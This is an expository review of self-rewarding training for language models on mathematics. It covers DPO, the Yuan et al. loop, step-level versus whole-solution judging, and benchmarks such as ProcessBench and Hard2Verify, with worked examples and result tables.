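# Self-rewarding at the level of reasoning steps: how language models judge, train on and correct their own mathematical reasoning

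## What self-rewarding training is and why it faltered on mathematics

In self-rewarding training, a language model grades its own outputs and then learns from the grades to improve. Researchers at Meta and New York University introduced it in January 2024 for general instruction following, such as answering questions, drafting text and explaining things. It improved instruction following by the usual measures but did little for mathematics. Later researchers have tried to adapt it to mathematics, some by having the model judge the individual steps of a solution and others by training it to find and fix its own mistakes. Both approaches need a model that judges its own reasoning well, and both use more outside help than the name "self-rewarding" suggests.

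### Training on preferences

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and then picking one. Training on a large body of text sets these probabilities, and later training adjusts them to make good answers more likely. When the model writes answers, it is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next action. A *reward* is a rating, usually a number, of how good an output is.

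The reward for chat assistants has traditionally come from people. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Engineers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. The engineers use these comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*, to score preferred answers higher. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly. They penalise it for straying too far from the fine-tuned model it started as, because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from.

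Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, removes the need for a separate reward model. Each training example is a prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer. For each answer, the training program compares its probability under the policy with its probability under a frozen copy, the *reference model*. It then adjusts the policy to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. The procedure doesn't depend on who chose the preferred answer, so the model itself could choose it.

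### The loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They worried that human preference data is limited in amount and quality, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the model it is used to train. So they had one model, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, both write responses and judge them. For judging, they used *LLM-as-a-judge*, which means prompting a language model to evaluate a text against stated criteria. The loop runs as follows.

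1. The researchers fine-tune the model on seed data: 3,200 human-written prompts and answers from the public Open Assistant dataset, and 1,630 examples of judging. A judging example contains a prompt, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no justifications, so an earlier fine-tuned model wrote those, and the researchers kept the ones whose scores agreed with the human ranking. They call the resulting model M1.
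2. A separate, fixed model (Llama 2-Chat) writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
3. M1 writes four different answers to each new prompt.
4. M1 scores each answer with a rubric that adds up points: one for relevance, one for covering a substantial part of the question, one for answering its basic elements usefully, one for a clear and well-organised reply, and one for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. Scores vary between attempts, so M1 scores every answer three times and the program takes the average.
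5. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the preferred and rejected halves of a pair. The program drops ties. The first round yielded 3,964 pairs.
6. DPO on these pairs turns M1 into M2. M2 then writes and scores answers in its turn, and 6,942 new pairs turn it into M3.

When Yuan and colleagues left out the seed judging examples, most scores converged on 4, and the first round produced only 541 usable pairs. The wording of the rubric also mattered. With the same model as judge, the additive rubric ordered pairs of answers as humans had in 65.1% of cases, compared with 26.6% for an older rubric that described five levels of quality.

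The training still needed considerable outside help. People wrote the seed answers, ranked them and composed the rubric. Another model supplied the new prompts, and a third, Anthropic's Claude 2, compared successive checkpoints so that the researchers knew when to stop training. "Self-rewarding" describes little more than where the preference labels come from after the first round. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, treat this family of methods as a boundary case because, although parts of the loop no longer use labelled preferences, many of the methods keep supervised initialisation, human-written prompts or human-defined judging formats.

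### What happened on mathematics

The mathematics results of this experiment were mixed, though later papers tend to summarise them as a decline. In the table, the baseline is the same Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the 3,200 seed answers alone, with no examples of judging.

| Measure | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
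| MT-Bench, all categories (out of 10) | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.30 | 3.50 |
| MT-Bench, reasoning | 5.30 | 4.35 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 50.72% | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| Agreement of the model's own judgements with human rankings (pairs) | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are sets of test prompts on which GPT-4 grades the answers. The win rate on AlpacaEval doubled in two rounds. Some of that gain may be due to longer answers, which tend to get better grades, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The average answer more than doubled in length between M1 and M3. However, the researchers also found improvement when they compared answers blind on 50 prompts themselves. The model also became a slightly better judge, although it was given no new judging examples.

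GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, which a program can check without a grader's opinion. Accuracy on these problems fell in each round, by about 2.6 points in total. On MT-Bench, however, the mathematics score rose. The reasoning score rose too, but never got back to the baseline's 5.30. On AlpacaEval, the researchers sorted the prompts by topic and found no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, a category with only 52 of the 805 prompts.

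"Stagnation" seems fairer than "decline", because the GSM8K drop is small and comes from a single training run, and M3 still beats both the baseline and the original Llama 2 (56.80%). But M1 already had that lead before any self-rewarding, and the two self-rewarding rounds reduced it.

Yuan and colleagues blamed the data. Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning, so they expected scores on benchmarks of this kind to stay flat or drop. But mathematical prompts did not fix the problem in a partial test reported in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its baseline applied the same whole-answer loop to Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models specialised in mathematics, using mathematical training questions. Averaged over six benchmarks, the smaller model (7 billion parameters) went from 51.9% to 53.1% over three rounds. The larger one (72 billion)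 rose from 57.1% to 58.7% and then fell to 55.8%. Nearly all of that fall comes from six problems in two small competition sets, so it is weak evidence of a decline. On the larger sets the 72-billion-parameter model hardly moved, going from 92.9% to 92.8% on GSM8K and from 76.4% to 76.1% on MATH, a collection of harder problems.

### Is the judge to blame?

One way to find out is to replace the model's scores with known correct answers. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), largely from the same group as the original experiment, did this and kept the rest of the loop. Llama-2-70B-chat wrote 30 solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. Solutions with the right final answer became winners and the others losers. After four rounds, accuracy on the GSM8K test problems had risen from 55.6% to 81.6%. Pang and colleagues remark that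 grading by the model itself is hard for reasoning tasks because the model would have to verify correctness.

That is good evidence that the loop can teach mathematics when the labels are right, but weaker evidence that the judge caused the earlier failure, because much else changed. Pang and colleagues trained on problems from the same source as the test, and on 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round where the original loop had fewer than 7,000. They also changed the training objective. One round of plain DPO on their correctly labelled pairs reached only 61.8%, against 73.1% with an added term that directly raises the probability of the winning solution. Plain DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the winning and losing solutions, but both probabilities can fall in the process, and in their GSM8K runs the winning solutions did become less likely. An unsuitable objective may therefore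 explain some of what looked like bad judging in the original loop.

Zhang and colleagues nonetheless attribute the problem mainly to the judge, for two reasons. The first is that a single score doesn't show which step went wrong. Suppose a ten-line solution gets 2 out of 5 because of a slip in line seven. If it becomes the rejected half of a pair, DPO trains the model against the whole solution, including the six sound lines before the slip.

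Their second reason is that long solutions are hard to score on an absolute scale. For a derivation with one dubious inference, it is hard to define what separates a 3 from a 4. The rubric in the original loop awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, none of which requires the mathematics to be correct. A fluent solution with a sign error could plausibly score four. In a check with GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues found that its scores for whole solutions were less stable, and agreed with human evaluation far less often, than its choices between two candidate steps. But because the model compared steps in pairs and scored solutions one at a time, the check cannot establish whether the smaller unit or the comparison made the difference.

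### A right answer from a wrong step

Known answers remove the need for a judge, but they leave a gap of their own. Take the task of finding the positive number x for which x² + 3x = 10, and this solution:

1. x² + 3x = 10
2. 2x + 3x = 10
3. 5x = 10
4. x = 2

The answer is correct, since 4 + 6 = 10, but line 2 is wrong because it replaces x² with 2x, and the two are equal only when x is 0 or 2. Lines 3 and 4 follow from line 2, so the solution contains one error and reaches the right number by luck. If the right-hand side were 18, the same method would give 3.6 instead of 3.

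A program that compares final answers gives this solution full marks. In the set-up of Pang and colleagues, the solution would be among the winners, and training would make the false substitution more likely. They acknowledge that their method measures the correctness of only the final answer, not the steps.

Researchers call this kind of feedback *outcome supervision* because it is based on the result, whereas *process supervision* is based on the steps. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, makes the same distinction between outcome reward models, which evaluate an output as a whole, and process reward models, which evaluate the intermediate steps.

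*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) separates final-answer error from trace error, meaning mistakes in the reasoning that leads to the answer. Outcome feedback reduced final-answer error with fewer labels than process feedback, but low trace error required process feedback or an approximation of it. Outcome feedback might therefore be enough for someone who needs only the answer, but not for someone who has to rely on the reasoning. A benchmark that checks only final answers can also miss much of what step-level training improves.

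### Judging, revising, and when the judging happens

Judging an answer and revising it are separate tasks, though a person marking homework often does both at once. A step-level judge receives the problem and the lines so far and gives a verdict on the next line. In the example, it should reject line 2. A whole-answer judge gives one score or verdict for all four lines. Revision produces new text, so the model would have to replace line 2 with something like (x + 5)(x − 2) = 0 and continue from there. A model may reject line 2 without being able to repair it, and a model that starts rewriting before it has found the error may spoil a correct line. *Intrinsic self-correction* is revision by the model that wrote the answer, with no outside feedback, and models that are only prompted to do it often fail.

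Wu sorts the uses of reward by whether they come during training, while the model is producing an answer, or afterwards. In self-rewarding training, the model's verdicts on its own answers are used to change its parameters, which affects every later answer. A model can also use its verdicts only when answering, for instance by writing several candidates and keeping the one it scores highest. This leaves its parameters unchanged, and the extra computation has to be repeated for every question. An improvement obtained this way shows that the model can pick out its better attempts, but not that training on them would make it better.

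A wrong judgment can also do more harm in training than in answering. If the model picks the wrong candidate while answering, only that answer is affected. In training, the same mistake becomes a preference pair, and the model that learns from the pair also judges the next round, so the mistake can affect later judgments.

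## Deciding what the model should judge: a step or a whole solution

Before a model can train on its own judgments, researchers must decide what it should judge. In the original loop, the model scored a whole answer out of five. Zhang and colleagues had the model choose the better of two possible next steps. Researchers have tried other options too, and each provides different information for training.

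### Five kinds of judgement

The table shows five kinds of judgement of the previous section's four-line solution to x² + 3x = 10. Line 2 wrongly replaces x² with 2x, but the solution still reaches the correct x = 2.

| Kind of judgement | A good judge's response | What training can use |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score for the solution | A low number, perhaps 1 out of 5 | A ranking of whole solutions |
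| Right/wrong verdict on the solution | Wrong, despite the correct answer | Solutions sorted into winners and losers |
| Verdict on each step | Line 1 right, line 2 wrong, lines 3 and 4 debatable | A label for every line |
| First-error position | 2 | A sound opening and the place where it goes wrong |
| Pairwise comparison of next steps | After line 1, (x + 5)(x − 2) = 0 beats 2x + 3x = 10 | A preferred and a rejected step with the same opening |

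Lines 3 and 4 follow correctly from a false line, so a judge could pass them as valid algebra or fail them because they inherit the mistake. Asking only for the first error avoids having to choose between these judgments.

Comparing two candidates is easier than scoring them because the judge needs no scale. But a comparison always produces a winner, even if both candidates are wrong, so a model trained only on comparisons may learn to prefer the less bad of two mistakes.

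Comparison also works for whole solutions. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, compare complete proofs in tournaments. Picking the best of eight proofs takes seven comparisons in a knockout, or 28 if every proof is compared with every other. Whether to judge steps or whole solutions is therefore a separate choice from whether to score or compare them, though experiments often change both at once.

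### What "reliable" can mean

Claims that one kind of judgement is more reliable than another can refer to at least three properties.

Researchers usually test a judge by having experts label some solutions and counting how often the judge gives the same label. High agreement doesn't prove that the judge followed the mathematics. On one set of human-labelled proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a crude rule that marked a proof right only if it contained a row of three dashes and the problem didn't contain the word "triangle". The rule matched the human label 65% of the time, which was better than GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often fail at geometry, and because the models that wrote most of the correct proofs often separated sections with dashes.

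Agreement on the position of an error can mislead in the same way. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that identified the faulty step in a problem about handshakes but then gave 22 as the corrected answer, when it should have been 12. The researchers therefore gave credit only when the judge also supplied a correction that led to a valid solution.

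A consistent judge gives the same verdict when asked again, even if the two candidates appear in the opposite order. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) applies a harder test by keeping the equation fixed and rewriting the worked solution in another valid way, which should not change the verdict. Consistency is necessary but easy to achieve, since a judge that approves everything is perfectly consistent.

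The most important property of a judge for self-rewarding is whether training on its verdicts makes the model better at mathematics. The other two properties don't determine this. A judge that scores every solution one point lower than a human would has zero exact agreement with humans, but it still puts the solutions in the right order, and preference training uses only the order. Conversely, a judge could agree with people on most pairs but misjudge the kind of step that the policy most needs to fix.

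### The evidence for comparing steps

In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4o check, comparisons of two steps had a consistency of 0.84 and an agreement with human evaluation of 0.88. Scores of whole solutions had a consistency of 0.72 and an agreement with human evaluation of only 0.32.

The gap in agreement is less decisive than it looks, for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues define neither measure and give no sample size. If agreement means an exact match, the two tasks also differ in difficulty, because random guessing would match a human's choice on half of all pairs but a human's score from 0 to 5 only about one time in six. And as the example of the harsh judge shows, a model can match few human scores exactly and still rank answers well. Llama 2's scores in the original loop, for instance, put most pairs of answers in the same order as humans had, though not on mathematics.

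Separating the effect of judging single steps from the effect of comparing rather than scoring would also require GPT-4o's scores for single steps and its comparisons of whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues then trained a different model, Qwen2.5-Math, which could have quite different strengths as a judge.

### How errors add up over many steps

A judge that is good at single steps can still be poor at whole solutions. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of good steps, and a solution counts as correct only if no step is flagged. The chance that all ten steps of a correct solution pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the judge rejects about 40% of correct ten-step solutions and 64% of correct twenty-step solutions.

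Now suppose one of the ten steps is bad and the judge catches bad steps 60% of the time. The solution passes only if the judge misses the bad step (0.4) and passes the nine good ones (0.95⁹, about 0.63). That happens about 25% of the time, so the judge rejects about 75% of these flawed solutions.

About 15 of those 75 percentage points come from solutions in which the judge missed the real error and flagged a correct step instead. Its verdict on the whole solution is then right by luck, but useless for locating the error. If the sixth step is the bad one, the judge identifies it as the first error only 46% of the time, because it must accept five good steps and then catch the bad one (0.95⁵ × 0.6).

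A whole-solution judge that rejected 20% of correct solutions and 70% of flawed ones would arguably be a better grader here than the step judge, despite catching slightly fewer errors. The step judge would benefit most from fewer false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of good steps instead of 5%, it would reject only 10% of correct solutions and still reject 63% of flawed ones.

Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the judge's mistakes on different steps are independent. They probably aren't, since the same model reads the same problem and notation each time. In the extreme case, where the judge misreads 5% of problems and flags every good step in them, it would reject only 5% of correct solutions. But it would also reject only 60% to 65% of flawed solutions, because it would lose most of the cases where it missed the real error but wrongly flagged a good step. If instead no solution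 ever had more than one false alarm, the judge would reject 50% of correct ten-step solutions.

Repeated judgments from the same model also help less because they are not independent. If the model tends to miss some kind of error, it may approve work containing that error all seven times it is asked.

Errors don't compound this way when the training program uses each verdict separately. A wrong comparison between two next steps produces one bad preference pair, and the verdicts on other steps can still be right. A test of whole-solution accuracy would not reveal this advantage of training on steps.

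### How well models find the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of first-error judgement. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from four existing collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Because some models start a new paragraph every few words and others hardly ever do, the researchers had another model divide the solutions into steps again without changing their content.

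At least three experts with doctoral-level mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution. When the first three disagreed, the researchers added up to two more, and dropped the solution if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of solutions. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts had agreed on only 48%. People can find it hard to say where a proof first goes wrong, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of how well a model finds errors.

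The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. Some results from December 2024 follow.

| Judge | Average score on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI's small reasoning model) | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (open reasoning model) | 71.5 |
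| GPT-4o | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.9 |

The last two models are closely related to those that Zhang and colleagues trained. Before any training as judges, they were much worse than GPT-4o at finding errors, so a good result for GPT-4o is weak evidence of how well they would judge their own work. Human labels helped the smaller model a lot.

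ProcessBench also measured how often solutions with a correct final answer contain an error in the reasoning. The rate was 3.5% for the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 51.8% for the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH. Checking the final answer is therefore a fair substitute for checking the reasoning on grade-school problems, but a bad one on olympiad problems.

These scores are out of date. By October 2025 the best process reward model had reached 78.3 on ProcessBench, and researchers had moved on to a harder test. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier mistake, so lines 3 and 4 of the example above would both be wrong. At finding the first error,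 the process reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3, and GPT-5 did best with 69.7. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what the best judges can now do.

Weaker judges approved nearly every step, so they recognised almost all the good steps but missed almost all the errors. A model trained in a self-rewarding loop with such a judge would learn little, because nearly every candidate would get the same verdict.

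Pandit and colleagues also compared two ways of asking models to find the first error in a solution. They asked 23 models for its position directly, and separately asked them to label every step, taking the first one marked wrong. Labelling every step raised the score for 12 models and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5 from 69.7 to 75.7, while ByteDance's open Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each step more closely, which mostly helps models that are already good at inspecting steps. If that is right, the better method depends on the judge, and might change as the judge improves during training.

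Pandit and colleagues then had the three models that wrote the solutions judge their own work. Each model labelled a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly, which the researchers take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weak evidence, though, because a model that approved every step would label correctly exactly the share it had written correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 called most steps correct regardless of which model had written them. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the bad steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, which is a bad sign for a method in which the same model writes and judges the solutions.

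### The same judge on whole solutions and on parts

The most direct way to compare judging steps with judging whole solutions is to have one model judge the same solutions both ways. Several groups have done this since 2025.

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared whole-solution and step-by-step judging on solutions to 204 competition problems. Graduate students with competition experience had labelled each solution as sound or flawed. Of the 146 problems with a final answer, the models had answered 80% correctly, but only 40% of the solutions had sound reasoning throughout. In the whole-solution condition, the judge read the full solution and gave one verdict. In the step condition, it judged each step in a separate query, and a single rejected step made the solution wrong. The judge saw the later steps for context but was told to decide only whether the current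 step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

In half of the runs, the researchers also gave the judge a list of typical errors to look for, such as guessing from examples or assuming the conclusion. The table gives the F1 score for detecting flawed solutions. F1 combines the share of the judge's rejections that were justified with the share of flawed solutions it rejected.

| Judge | Whole | Steps | Whole, with error list | Steps, with error list |
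|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Splitting the solution helped in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash without the error list, and with the list its gain from splitting was negligible. The list helped every judge, and it helped three of the four more than splitting did. Telling the judge what errors to look for may therefore matter as much as splitting the solution.

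This kind of F1 also gives no credit for accepting a sound solution. Because most of the solutions were flawed, a judge that rejected everything would score about 75 on the 146 problems with a final answer. Judging step by step gives the judge more chances to reject, so some of the improvement could come from greater strictness rather than better mathematics.

Splitting was also expensive. With QwQ-32B it cost $2.18 for the whole set instead of $0.84.

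*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a bigger gap. A single model asked to assess whole solutions agreed poorly with human labels on 80 examples. A panel of five judges, one for the final answer and four that each checked the steps for a particular kind of flaw, reached an F1 of 0.93. But the panel's judges were more specialised as well as judging different parts of the solution, so clearer instructions could explain this result too.

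Mahdavi and colleagues, at NVIDIA, had a model divide each proof into steps, judge the steps independently and combine the verdicts. This did no better than judging the proof as a whole. They knew that Guo and colleagues had reported a benefit, and their other experiments suggest one reason why such tests disagree. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged whole proofs using one published prompt, only 18% of the proofs it approved were correct. With another published prompt, 58% were, though the model approved 87% of the correct proofs instead of nearly all of them. A comparison between judging steps and judging whole proofs therefore depends heavily on how good the whole-proof prompt is.

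The most careful test of the question so far is probably in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026). They start from the premise that models miss errors more often than they invent them, so they check a proof several times and reject it if any check finds a serious flaw. They call this pessimistic verification. A majority vote helps much less, because an error found in only one check out of five is outvoted. Pandit and colleagues had also found that voting over repeated judgements hardly helped.

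The checks come in three versions:

- The simple version repeats a check of the whole proof.
- The vertical version cuts the proof into chunks of a few lines and checks each chunk once. The judge still sees the whole proof but has to concentrate on the chunk.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a flaw.

The following results are for 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. The score is the harmonic mean used in ProcessBench, applied to verdicts on whole proofs. The researchers count input and output tokens (word fragments) together, weighted by price.

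| Judge | Method | Score | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check of the whole | 0.78 | 2,976 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve checks of the whole | 0.87 | 35,676 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, up to seven checks | 0.85 | 7,147 |
| Qwen3-30B | One check of the whole | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| Qwen3-30B | Twelve checks of the whole | 0.77 | 40,667 |
| Qwen3-30B | Progressive, up to seven checks | 0.79 | 11,680 |

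Checking a proof in parts helps mainly by saving computation. Twelve readings of the whole proof did about as well as the progressive method but used three and a half to five times as much computation. The vertical version, which reads only the parts, did better than a single check when the chunks were small enough, but its results varied more between datasets. Huang and colleagues recommend the version that combines both views.

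Their figures also allow a rough test of the independence assumption. A single check by GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 7.7% of correct proofs. Seven independent checks at that rate would reject 43%, but the progressive method rejected only 14.3%. Either the false alarms cluster in the same proofs, or checking a part of a proof raises fewer of them than checking the whole. In both cases, assuming independence overstates how often this judge rejects correct proofs. The progressive method also raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84%.

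Huang and colleagues read a sample of those apparent false alarms, the proofs that human graders had accepted and the method had rejected. For Gemini 3 Pro, 8 of 10 contained a critical error that the graders had missed. For Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 rejections were nonsense. The researchers were assessing their own method, but the results suggest that measuring judges by their agreement with humans is starting to underrate the strongest ones. The results also suggest that weaker models, the kind academic groups usually train, are more likely to reject good work for bad reasons when asked to check more closely.

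These experiments used the verdicts to grade or revise solutions, not to train a solver. In the one closest to a practical test, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro revise its proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad until they passed its own checks. It scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the progressive method. With only six problems, the difference between 17 and 22 could easily be chance.

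### The case for grading the whole

Some flaws don't belong to any one step. Take a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n:

1. Suppose n is even.
2. Then n² is even too.
3. The sum of two even numbers is even, so n² + n is even.

Every line is correct, but the proof never deals with odd n. A judge that checks only whether each line follows from the ones before it would pass all three, while one that compares the whole proof with the problem should detect that half the cases are missing. A solution can also be valid line by line but answer a different question from the one asked.

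Real solutions contain gaps of this kind. For one problem in Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 split its argument into cases and left one out, and Seed-OSS-36B approved the step. Human annotators caught the gap while labelling steps, so judging steps can work here if the judge checks whether each step does what the proof needs as well as whether it is true. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) allows for such flaws by having its judge assign each rubric item to a numbered step, or to 0 if the item spans the whole solution.

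A step can also look wrong until a later one repairs it. A writer may state a claim and prove it two lines later, or make an arithmetic slip and then correct it. A strict step judge would flag the line, and a first-error label would mark it as the point where the solution failed. Someone grading the whole solution would probably accept it. Graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of human-graded proofs, were instructed to count a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7, and to deduct one point for an easily fixed computational mistake or an easily settled edge case.

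Step judges and whole-solution judges sometimes disagree because they apply different standards, not because one is less skilled. Mahdavi and colleagues required 6 points out of 7 on one of their datasets, while Huang and colleagues required all 7. The same proof with a small slip could pass in one experiment and fail in the other without either judge making a mistake.

Whole-solution verdicts are also easier to check than verdicts on single steps. If the final answer is known, a program can at least confirm that the model rejected every solution with a wrong answer. Checking a verdict on a single step requires paying experts to read the step.

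Guo et al. and Huang et al. show the judge the complete solution while it examines a part, which reduces the risk that it misses the wider context. This works for grading finished solutions, but not for a model choosing between two possible next steps as it writes, because the later steps that might justify or repair a candidate don't exist yet.

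## Teaching a model to judge reasoning steps

Without training, small models are bad at choosing between possible next steps. Zhang and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B three examples of comparing two next steps and then tested it on 500 pairs. It picked the better step 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then taught the model to copy stronger models, one of which had learned from human labels. Other researchers have trained judges using only a model's own judgements, or using labels that a program derives from known final answers.

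### Copying a stronger judge

Zhang and colleagues found no existing dataset of comparisons between steps, so they built one:

1. They fine-tuned a general 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to 12,000 problems. This produced a process reward model (PRM), which gives every step a probability of being "+" (good) and not "-" (bad).
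2. A policy model explored many ways of continuing each solution, in a tree search. At each depth of the tree, the researchers paired the candidate step that the PRM rated highest with the one it rated lowest.
3. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 compared the two steps and explained its choice. The researchers kept a pair only if o1 preferred the same step as the PRM.
4. o1 judged each pair again with the steps in the opposite order. The researchers dropped the pair if o1 changed its mind.

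This left 4,679 pairs with written judgements. The researchers set aside 500 for testing and fine-tuned the model on the rest, together with 28,889 worked solutions that o1 had split into numbered steps. They then trained the model for three rounds on its own judgements, with no new seed data. The table shows how often the model picked the better step in the test pairs.

| Model | Untrained | After seed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
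|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 57.2% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 72 billion parameters | 73.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% |

Seeding the models with about 4,200 examples made them much better at judging steps, although part of the gain may come from learning the required format, since the untrained models had seen only three examples. Zhang and colleagues see a slight dip in accuracy after seeding, then a recovery as the models got better at mathematics, but the biggest change was 1.2 points, or six pairs out of 500. It is safer to conclude that three rounds of training on mathematics didn't damage the models' judging.

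The test probably overstates how good the judges are. Its labels come from the same PRM and o1 that produced the training examples, so a model that had learned their shared mistakes would get credit for repeating them. The filters also removed every pair on which the PRM and o1 disagreed or o1 gave inconsistent judgments, and those were presumably the hardest. The remaining pairs compare the best candidate with the worst, whereas in the training loop the model compares all six of its candidates with one another, and many of those pairs are likely to be closer in quality.

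Finding an error is also a different task from choosing the better of two steps. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model trained on the same human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first error. Zhang and colleagues trained a different model, but this score is a reason not to read 92.8% as near-perfect judgement of mathematics.

The seed data therefore brings a lot of outside information into a "self-rewarding" method. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to judge from a PRM ten times its size, from o1, and indirectly from the people who labelled PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the seeded model directly affects the later rounds.

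### Training a judge without labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, tried to do without human labels, stronger models and known answers. They start from the fact that a language model already has an opinion about each step, in the form of the probabilities it gives to "+" and "-" as the next symbol. They rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1 and use them to score each candidate position for the first error:

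S(j) = log p⁻(j) + the sum of log p⁺(t) over all steps t before j

Here p⁻(j) is the probability of "-" after step j, and p⁺(t) is the probability of "+" after step t. For the candidate "no error", the score is the sum of log p⁺ over all the steps. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the score for step j measures how likely the model would be to approve every step before j and then reject j.

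Take a three-step solution in which the probabilities of "+" are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7.

| First error | Product of probabilities | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | −0.62 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108 | −2.23 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.252 | −1.38 |

Step 2 scores highest. Step 3 has no effect on that score, because the score doesn't include steps after the first error. "No error" comes second, because the model assigns step 2 a 40% chance of being correct.

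Scores like these reflect only what the model can tell from a single solution. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore score solutions together, about 13 at a time. They join the solutions into a single text, mark each with a candidate error position, and average the scores. The model reads each solution after the earlier ones and their proposed labels. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input, so consistent and sensible labels for the earlier solutions should make the right label for the next one more probable.

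But a consistent set of wrong labels can score well too. If every solution so far is labelled as having an error in step 1, the model becomes more likely to predict that label for the next solution, whatever the mathematics. The same happens if every solution is labelled as having no error. The researchers observed both failures and added a penalty that applies when roughly three quarters of the labels in a batch are of these two kinds.

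The judge is a copy of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a small number of trainable weights added. It proposes error positions for a batch of solutions, and reinforcement learning uses the joint score as a reward to make high-scoring proposals more likely. The solutions come from PRM800K with the human labels removed. After training, the judge reads one solution at a time.

The training objective also includes an *entropy* term, which rewards the judge for spreading its probability over several positions. The judge stayed close to guessing when this term had too much weight, but when it had too little, the judge became almost certain of its answers within 400 training steps and stopped exploring alternatives. The researchers chose an intermediate weight by watching for collapse during training, which requires no labels.

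The table gives ProcessBench scores for the trained judge and for the original model scoring each solution separately.

| Problems | Original model | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 26.6 | 39.8 |

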